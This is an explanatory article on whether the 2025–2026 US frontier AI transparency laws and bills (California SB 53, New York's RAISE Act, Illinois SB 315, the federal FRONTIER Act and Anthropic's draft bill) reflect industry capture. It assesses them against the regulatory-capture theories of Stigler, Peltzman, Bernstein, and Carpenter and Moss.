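# Regulatory capture and reliance on industry expertise in drafting frontier AI law

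## Frontier AI transparency laws and the company proposals that preceded them

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable AI systems, and members of Congress have introduced a federal bill on the same subject. The laws require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Several of those companies already did much of this voluntarily, and one, Anthropic, proposed making it compulsory before California did.

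Critics call the result regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the law or its enforcement away from the public interest and toward its own. They argue that lawmakers made what the companies were willing to do the legal standard, which gave the public less protection than it needed. Defenders reply that only a handful of firms had experience managing the risks of such systems, so legislators who wanted workable rules had good reason to start with what those firms had learned. Judging between these views requires knowing what the laws contain and the order in which the laws and the proposals appeared.

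### What companies published before any law

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators needed a test that a company can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, so they chose whether training uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Heavier duties apply above a revenue or spending threshold, so that a young firm with one very large model and few customers has lighter duties than an established one.

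Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and committed the company to specific safeguards once a model reached them. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish such a document, which American statutes now call a frontier AI framework. Developers had also begun routinely releasing a report with each major model, usually called a "system card", on what they had tested and found.

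No official could enforce any of this, so a company could rewrite its policy, release a model months before the report on it, or publish nothing.

A transparency regime makes these practices mandatory. Developers must publish safety policies, report on new models and disclose serious incidents, but the law does not prescribe how safe a model must be. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so one that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it has complied. The state can punish a developer for failing to publish a policy, departing from the one it published, or lying about it.

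### How a bill becomes binding

In a state, both houses of the legislature must pass the same text, and the governor then signs or vetoes it. New York's governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes in its next session, a custom that shaped the state's AI law. In Congress, a member introduces a bill, a committee may amend it and send it on, the House and Senate must pass identical text, and the president signs or vetoes it. A bill lapses if it has not completed this process by the end of the two-year Congress, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A discussion draft has no legal standing until a member introduces it, whether a legislator or a company wrote it.

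A federal statute can also override state laws, which is called preemption. If Congress sets a ceiling, states may not require more than the federal rule does, whereas a floor overrides only weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. The difference matters a lot to frontier developers because so far the only binding American laws on their safety practices come from the states.

There have been earlier federal attempts to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national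 standard". The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### California: a veto, a proposal and a statute

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to maintain the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it selected models by cost and size,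 which might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

On July 7, 2025, Anthropic published a transparency proposal that would have covered only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Those developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk and a system card for each new model, and would face penalties for false statements about their compliance. Two days later, Wiener announced that he was rewriting SB 53, until then a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing, as a transparency bill. He credited the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto.

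Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal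 use of its models. The law protects employees who raise concerns about such risks.

The companies took different positions on SB 53:

- Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, before the legislature's final vote.
- OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to ask that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.
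- Meta called the law a positive step once Newsom had signed it.
- Google seems to have taken no prominent position in its own name, though the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that it has helped to fund, lobbied against the bill.
- xAI, whose owner Elon Musk had backed SB 1047, seems to have stayed out of the argument.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's final vote. That version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments, which the legislature passed in early 2026. The amended act drops the bar on release, adopts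 much of California's vocabulary and its $500 million revenue threshold, and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It differs from California's law in requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and in creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but, unlike them, requires independent audits. An auditor can compare what a developer published with what it did. Without audits, only the developer's own staff and, after the fact, a prosecutor can make that comparison.

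### The federal bill and Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on frontier models for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included duties to publish and report, whistleblower protections, and a role for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the government to assess a developer's safety framework and compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors including Trahan, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan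 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has, together with its affiliates and over the preceding 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, the bill and California's SB 53 differ on which developers count as large. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A firm that earned $600 million last year but had spent only $900 million on AI development over three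 years would be large only in California. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the federal thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

Each tier adds duties:

- All frontier developers would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours.
- Large developers would also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that met minimum federal requirements, register with the department, and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance.
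- Very large developers would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate.

H.R. 9925 goes further than a transparency regime in two ways. First, the verification organization would measure a developer against a standard set by Congress rather than the company, which requires enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Second, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The same section would bar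 any other federal officer, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

In return, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets of the clause. The bill drops the three-year limit that was in the June draft. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and control of their own purchasing. The bill does not define "new", so courts would probably have to decide how much of an existing statute the word covers.

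On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had been pitching a draft federal bill to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries the report and the company's confirmation that the draft put into legal form an "Advanced AI Framework" it had published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the bill an early, private draft. According to the note, the framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers, report incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to periodic review by evaluators registered there.

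Anthropic's draft differs from H.R. 9925 on how the government could stop a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. According to CNA, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls. The House bill also names chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The draft would preempt state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft fits that position only if it is itself a strong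 law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it is not. Within days the company said that it would revise the text, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The table sets the two earliest state laws beside the two federal texts.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalties and enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
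|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; large developers publish and follow a framework | Up to $1 million per violation; only the attorney general can sue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; attorney general | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
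| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced | Three tiers: above 10²⁶ operations; more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months; more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Model reports and 72-hour incident reports; then a framework, yearly audit and registration; then independent verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order, with prison for willful violations; federal and participating state attorneys general | Introduced July 23, 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
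| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Under the June 2026 framework: very large models, and more than $500 million a year from AI or more than $1 billion a year in AI research | Testing, safety plans, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection, periodic outside evaluation | A federal judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft; Anthropic has promised revisions |

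### Federal steps since October 2026

Congress has passed no frontier AI law since the draft became public, but Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would replace the ceiling with a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits from developers that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her office promised the full text later.

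Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, wants a vote before this Congress ends on another bill, H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic risk by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. If H.R. 9925 does not pass by January 3, its sponsors must reintroduce it, and any bill the new Congress passes will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

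### Why resemblance does not show authorship

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal and SB 53 both call for a published framework, a report on each model and penalties for false statements, and both focus on the largest firms. The proposal appeared two days before Wiener's rewrite of the bill. The overlap and timing alone do not show that Anthropic wrote the statute.

But the ideas that SB 53 shares with Anthropic's proposal were already public in other sources. The Seoul commitments had covered frameworks since May 2024, and SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a version of their safety protocols, a year before Anthropic made its proposal. SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents to the state, which Anthropic's July 2025 list did not include. A senator's staff could have written the bill from these materials and the expert group's advice without any wording from a company.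 They could also have had a good deal of help from companies, and the finished text would look much the same either way.

Company proposals also copy from legislation. Anthropic's October 2026 draft takes language from California's laws, according to both Business Today and Baker Botts. The company suggested a revenue cut-off of about $100 million in July 2025 and of $500 million, California's figure, in June 2026. The draft would require evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours and would allow developers to pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. H.R. 9925 had contained a 72-hour deadline and a similar rule on auditors' fees since July. The House bill also lists nine matters that a framework must address, which follow SB 53's list almost item by item, though nobody takes this as a sign that California's legislators wrote the bill. Legislators and lobbyists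 reuse wording that has already passed one legislature, partly because companies have by then built their compliance around it.

Dates help a little in working out which text borrowed from which, since a text cannot have borrowed from one that did not yet exist. But publication dates do not account for the private drafts and meetings in which most bargaining over a bill takes place. Anthropic's federal draft, for example, was private until someone leaked it.

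## Stigler's economic theory of regulation

Dates and shared wording cannot settle whether a company obtained a law for its own benefit. Another approach is to work out what a law would contain if an industry had obtained it, and then compare the statutes with that. The best-known theory for doing this comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which officials then design and run mainly for the industry's benefit.

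Stigler came to the question by studying the regulation of electric utilities with Claire Friedland. They found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022). Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" proposed that legislatures supply regulation to whoever offers the most political support in return, whereas many economists had assumed that legislatures regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly.

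### What an industry can gain

A government can do something that no company lawfully can, which is to coerce. It can take money through taxes, and it can order people and firms to act against their wishes. Stigler treated this power as a resource that an industry can put to use, and he listed four benefits that an industry may seek:

- **Subsidies.** American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, some of it for flights that carried no mail.
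- **Control of entry.** The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let a single new major carrier start up since Congress created the board in 1938.
- **Power over substitutes and complements.** Butter producers want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Airlines support subsidies for airports.
- **Price-fixing.** Even when newcomers cannot enter, existing firms may undercut one another, so they want an official to enforce a minimum price.

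Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, because newcomers dilute every other benefit. His example was the limit on oil imports, which cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. But cash would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share, whereas the import quotas went to companies already in the business.

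Richard Posner, then a law professor at Chicago, pointed out in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) that this argument has a gap, because Congress could have limited cash payments to companies that existed on a given date. He also thought the Arab oil embargo had made the official reason for the quotas, national defense, harder to dismiss.

Stigler described three limits on what an industry gains from regulation. First, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 percent. Second, official procedures cause delay, which raised the price of natural gas by 5 to 6 percent according to one study. Third, outsiders gain some influence over decisions. For example, the government assigned television channels to small communities when the industry would have earned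 more by concentrating them in large ones.

### Why a few firms can outbid the public

Stigler argued that an industry gains less from such favors than everyone else loses, so an informed majority would vote against them. His explanation of why this seldom happens is now usually called the logic of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

Citizens vote rarely, and they choose between candidates who each stand for many policies. Learning about oil quotas takes time, and one vote is unlikely to change the result. The $5 billion cost came to about $25 a year for each American, too little to justify the effort. A refiner with a large quota, however, has a strong reason to follow the issue closely.

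Organizing is also harder for a large group. Each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so many leave the work to others, a problem economists call free riding. Coglianese notes that Mancur Olson had described this problem six years before Stigler. Stigler conjectured that an industry with few firms can invest more in its campaign.

If a legislator refuses favors to ten large industries, each will back a challenger at the next election, while the people he has saved from ten small losses will hardly notice. Stigler therefore thought that a politician could not stay in office by opposing every favor, even though most voters lose from most of them.

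In return, the industry gives a political party the votes and resources it needs. The resources include campaign contributions, jobs for party workers, and services such as a businessman's help with fundraising. Stigler suspected, without giving data, that legislators are also paid outside politics. He observed that many are lawyers, and that a company can legally hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician.

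A company that gives a legislator a finished bill is arguably contributing a service of this kind. Frontier developers employ too few people to deliver many votes, so under the theory we would expect them to offer money and expert help.

### How Stigler tested the theory

Stigler's better test of his theory used the weight limits that every American state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, wanted low limits, and farmers, who owned nearly a million trucks, wanted high ones. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds of cargo for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

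Stigler used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor separately, to see whether the same interests explained the limits across the country. The table gives his estimates, converted to pounds.

| Characteristic of the state | Why he expected it to matter | Change in limit, four-wheel trucks (48 states) | Change in limit, six-wheel trucks (46 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
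| One more farm truck per 1,000 farm workers | Farmers wanted heavier trucks | +34 pounds | +44 pounds |
| One more mile in the average railroad haul | Trucks competed less with long-haul railroads | +29 pounds | +79 pounds |
| One more percentage point of roads with a high-quality surface | Heavy trucks did less damage to good roads | +264 pounds | +253 pounds |

All the estimates had the expected sign, and together the three factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler described all three as statistically significant, but the estimate for road quality in the six-wheel equation was too imprecise to be significant. Road quality is the factor that a legislature concerned only with the public would have considered. The results show that farmers and railroads mattered, but they don't rule out that the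 public interest did too.

Stigler's test on occupational licensing produced weaker results. Licensing limits entry to an occupation, so he expected large occupations, and those concentrated in cities where members could organize easily, to obtain licensing laws earlier. For eleven occupations, he compared the year each state first required a license with the occupation's size and its share of members in large cities. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted, but several of the others went in the opposite direction. Stigler wrote that the results were "not robust" and partly blamed crude data, such as his use of 1930 counts of barbers, whom 14 states were already licensing by 1910.

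Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professional occupations. Licensed professionals earned more, an average of $8,741 a year against $5,768, and fewer of them worked for businesses that would have had reason to resist licensing. But licensing may itself have raised their earnings, and Stigler assumed that the difference existed beforehand. In this comparison, neither an occupation's size nor its concentration in cities was related to licensing.

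### Peltzman's model of the compromise

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, thought the original theory overstated how much the winning group gets. As Peltzman read it, interest groups bid for the state's power and one of them wins the right to tax everybody else. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed mathematically why an official who wants to stay in office would normally divide the gains.

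In Peltzman's model, an official sets the price, p, that a regulated industry may charge. His political support, M(p, π), falls when the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with the industry's profit, π, because producers are grateful. Profit depends on the price and on production cost, c, through the function π = f(p, c). It rises with the price until it peaks at the price a monopolist would charge.

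Suppose the official raises the price slightly. The direct effect on his support is M_p, which is negative. The increase also adds f_p to the industry's profit, and each extra dollar of profit brings him M_π in support, so the indirect effect is M_π times f_p. At the price that gives him the most support, the two effects cancel:

M_p + M_π f_p = 0

The official would gain by raising the price if the sum were positive and by cutting it if the sum were negative. Because M_p is negative and M_π is positive, the equation can hold only if f_p is positive, which means that a further price increase would still add to profit. The official therefore sets the price below the one a monopolist would choose, where profit is at its maximum and f_p is zero.

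An invented example shows why. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600. Suppose also that the official gains one point of support for each dollar of profit and loses 20 points for each dollar added to the price. If he cuts the price from $60 to $59, profit falls by only $1 and he gains 20 points from consumers. Each further $1 cut reduces profit by more than the last. He stops at $50, where profit is $1,500, because the next cut would lose him 21 points from the industry and gain him only 20 from consumers.

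The industry would get its ideal price only if consumers did not resist the last increase, and consumers would get theirs only if profits brought the official no support. The actual price falls between these extremes and depends on how strongly each side responds. If each dollar added to the price in the example lost the official 60 points, he would set the price at $30, which leaves a profit of only $700. Peltzman did not try to measure these responses, so his model predicts a compromise but not how favorable it will be to the industry.

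Peltzman predicted that the compromise would favor producers more in a depression and consumers more in an expansion, because the official divides losses as well as gains between them. The official should gain most by regulating markets that start at one extreme, such as competitive trucking or monopolistic railroads. Peltzman also reexamined the electricity study, whose estimates showed no effect on rates in 1912 but a reduction of about 10 percent by 1937. He thought this might be the shift toward consumers that his model predicts in a growing industry.

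### Bernstein and the aging agency

Political scientists had described captured agencies well before Stigler. Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) has a chapter on the "life cycle" of regulatory commissions, in which a legislature creates an agency to restrain an industry and, over the years, the industry comes to dominate the agency. This may happen partly because the legislature moves on to other problems and stops supervising the agency, as Posner proposed.

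Posner thought the life-cycle account left too much unexplained, including why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not have stopped the legislature from creating it. The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, was also the reverse of what the account predicted. The railroads supported the original law of 1887, which protected their cartels, but later amendments, including one that let the commission cap their rates, were less favorable to them. The commission also came to regulate truckers and barge lines, and the theory did not predict which industry would win.

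Stigler's account avoids the first two objections because the industry may have wanted the agency from the start. He thought criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring railroads was like criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, appointing better people would not help unless the source of the commission's political support changed.

Stigler's theory concerns how rules are written, so it applies directly when a company drafts a frontier AI bill or proposes its contents. It applies equally to Anthropic's draft, to OpenAI's request that California accept compliance with other regimes, and to any company's efforts to defeat a bill. Bernstein's account concerns enforcement, and there is little enforcement to apply it to yet because the state offices that receive developers' reports are so new.

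### Deregulation and laws that industries opposed

Some industries have lost the protection they had won, which Stigler's theory seems to imply should not happen. In 1978 Congress passed a law ending the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares, and in 1980 it opened interstate trucking to many more competitors, although trucking companies and the Teamsters union fought the change. Kroszner and Hahn (1989) estimated in *The mismanagement of air transport* that airline deregulation alone might be saving more than $15 billion a year.

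The truckers had a lot to lose from reform. In 1967 the carrier Eazor Express bought another company's operating rights for $260,000, and in 1973 it sold the rights alone for $860,000, according to Reason's *Regulation of the Truckers, by the Truckers, for the Truckers*. Buyers paid such sums because the government limited competition. Tullock, an economist who studied politics with the same tools as Stigler, had warned that people who expect to lose from a reform will oppose it loudly unless they are compensated. The consumers who stood to gain were the kind of large, scattered group that Stigler expected to lose political contests.

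Noll (2016), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, attributes the deregulation of the late 1970s largely to economic research. Crandall, in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, concluded that the theories of Stigler and Peltzman were not much help in predicting when deregulation or new regulation would succeed.

Peltzman had noticed an early sign of the problem in 1976. Airlines' costs per mile fall as flights get longer, but in 1968 the board's fares passed on only part of that saving, so long flights were priced further above cost than short ones. His model predicted this kind of cross-subsidy. By 1974, however, the board had brought fares into line with costs, letting fares on the shortest flights more than double while those on the longest rose by less than 30 percent. Peltzman wrote, "I will not pretend that my model offers any insight into this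 recent behavior."

The theory can still explain some of the deregulation. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, restated its premise that politicians pursue their own interests like everyone else. On that premise, deregulation must have gained them more support than it lost them. Perhaps protection was no longer worth much to the industry. Posner had observed that airlines, unable to compete on price, competed by buying newer aircraft and offering more flights, which raised their costs and reduced their profits. This explanation does not fit trucking, where the 1973 sale suggests that protection was still very valuable.

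Another possibility is that the public began to pay attention. Weingast (1978) modeled agencies whose policies follow electoral rewards. Producers dominate when the public stops voting on an issue, but a captured agency can revive when the public starts voting on it again. This fits deregulation better, though it makes the result depend on public attention, which a model based on each group's size and stakes does not predict.

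Laws that industries opposed raise a similar difficulty. Posner listed automobile safety and emission standards, pollution controls, and truth-in-lending and truth-in-packaging laws, which he thought did not obviously come from interest-group pressure. The car industry was an especially awkward case because it failed to stop the safety and emission rules, even though he had expected its few firms to organize easily and its many employees to bring it votes. Stigler had allowed for burdensome regulations but called them exceptional.

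Defenders of the theory looked for less obvious beneficiaries of regulation. Peltzman later cited research by Leone and Jackson on how producers might profit from pollution rules. A law can also help a firm by raising its rivals' costs. Posner considered whether emission standards had hurt foreign carmakers more than American ones and found the idea implausible without evidence. Peltzman's model can explain a law that costs an industry money, because an official who expects strong public support will impose one. But it could explain the opposite outcome equally well unless someone first measured how much support each side could offer.

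Posner's main complaint was that the economic theory of regulation was "so spongy" that almost any observation could be reconciled with it. He knew of only three studies that had tested it against other interest-group theories, and he thought only the one on truck weights clearly supported it. He also objected that researchers had picked industries that seemed to fit instead of drawing a random sample of laws. Peltzman acknowledged that his own paper contained almost no tests. The theory is therefore better at predicting which groups will press hardest, and for what, than which of them will win.

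### Predictions for a disclosure law

Posner counted truth in lending, a disclosure law, among the cases that Stigler's theory has trouble explaining. A transparency regime for AI is hard to explain for the same reason, because it provides no subsidy, licenses nobody and fixes no price. If Stigler is right, frontier developers should have had little reason to want such a regime for its own sake, so a developer that supports one should be getting something else from it.

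A disclosure law could benefit the developers that propose it by imposing a cost that weighs more on rivals, or by protecting them from a stricter law. Stigler called the state a potential "resource or threat" to every industry, and a company that fears a heavy rule may gain a lot by getting a light one instead. The theory therefore predicts that developers will propose disclosure when a stricter bill is pending or has just failed. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal fits this prediction, since it followed the veto of SB 1047 and appeared while New York's original RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision. But the timing is weak evidence, because a company that sincerely thought disclosure was the best policy would have had the same reasons to speak up then.

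Preemption provides a sharper test of the theory, because developers could not get a federal ceiling through voluntary disclosure. If they support the FRONTIER Act because of that ceiling, their support should weaken under Representative Trahan's revision, which would remove it. If any developer backed the revised bill as strongly as the original, that would be evidence against the theory.

Peltzman's model can be adapted by replacing price with the strictness of the law, s. Public support rises with strictness, so M_s is positive, while profit falls or barely changes, so f_s is negative or close to zero. The official's best choice satisfies M_s + M_π f_s = 0. A duty that developers already perform costs them almost nothing, so an official who imposes it gains public support and loses hardly any from industry. The official then adds costlier duties until the next one would lose more support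 than it gained.

The state laws broadly follow this pattern. California and New York kept the duties that the largest developers already performed and dropped the ban on release, while Illinois added audits. But a legislature that cared only about the public might also start with practices that had worked. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether legislators dropped the costlier duties because they doubted that these would reduce risk or because they feared the companies' opposition.

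Stigler expected the public to do better whenever information became easier for ordinary citizens to obtain, so an effective disclosure law would weaken the advantage that his theory attributes to industry. Self-interested developers should therefore be more comfortable publishing documents they write themselves than undergoing audits or reporting results in a common format that lets outsiders compare companies. Anthropic's federal draft includes periodic outside evaluation, which counts somewhat against a simple version of this prediction.

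Weingast's model suggests that the rules will loosen if the public loses interest and tighten after a serious incident. Loosening would be easiest to miss in details that officials can change without a vote. For example, H.R. 9925 would let the Commerce Department change the bill's thresholds, but only to relieve developers of duties.

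## What counts as capture and how it can be proved

Stigler explained which rules an industry would want, but a statute can contain such a rule without the industry having obtained it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Harvard Business School professor David Moss argued that observers diagnose capture too readily, often from little more than a plausible story, and set out a stricter test.

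### The definition and its parts

Carpenter and Moss define capture as the process, or the result, of an industry deliberately and repeatedly pushing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition covers both the text of a law and the way officials apply it. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should establish three things:

1. A standard of the public interest, stated clearly enough that critics could show it to be wrong.
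2. A shift in policy away from that standard and toward what the industry wants.
3. Action by the industry, intended to produce the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a sound policy happens to suit it. Carpenter and Moss therefore count a case as capture only if the firms acted knowingly. They accept that this will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture in AI more loosely, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, whether or not the firms intended it.

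The requirement that the push be repeated is hard to apply to a statute, which a legislature usually passes once. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* (2016) whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would be enough to count as capture, and found no accepted answer. For frontier AI laws, the requirement could reasonably be read to mean that several provisions, or the laws of several states, moved in the companies' direction after the companies acted, since one lengthened deadline would prove little.

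### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new set of rules, than with the rules the industry has obtained. It is weak if industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but the public still gains from having it.

An invented law shows the difference. Suppose a state requires an outside laboratory to test every powerful AI model before release. The tests prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $20 million, so the public gains $80 million. Developers could distort this law in several ways:

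| Version of the law | Harm prevented | Cost of testing | Cost to customers of reduced competition | Net gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | $100 million | $20 million | None | $80 million |
| Weak capture: established developers obtain a flat fee that some small rivals cannot afford | $100 million | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Strong capture: established developers obtain a clause that allows only existing firms to submit models for testing | $100 million | $20 million | $150 million | A loss of $70 million |
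| Corrosive capture: developers persuade the agency to accept their own test results | $15 million | $5 million | None | $10 million |

Repealing the law would help the public in the strong case, although removing the clause would help much more. In the weak case, repeal would cost the public the $50 million it still gains from the law.

In corrosive capture, the industry makes regulation less strict than the public interest requires or the legislature intended, instead of using regulation to keep rivals out as Stigler expected. The term describes the direction of the distortion, so corrosive capture can be weak or strong. In the table it is weak, because the public still gains $10 million, even though the law has lost most of its value. A corroded law needs strengthening or replacing, since repeal would remove the remaining restrictions on the industry.

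Preemption can also corrode regulation. Carpenter and Moss cite rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies exempted national lenders from state mortgage laws. A federal ceiling on AI rules could have a similar effect if it displaced stricter state laws. Whether that amounted to capture would depend on who obtained the ceiling and why.

A law can serve the public even if legislators wrote it only to please an industry. Carpenter and Moss would call such a law weakly captured at most, because they measure the degree of capture by how much the public loses rather than by the officials' intentions.

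### Why agreement with the industry is not proof

Stigler wrote that researchers should deduce a regulation's true purpose from its actual effects, since the announced purpose might have little to do with them. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who uses this method to look for winners will almost certainly find them, along with an organization that represents them.

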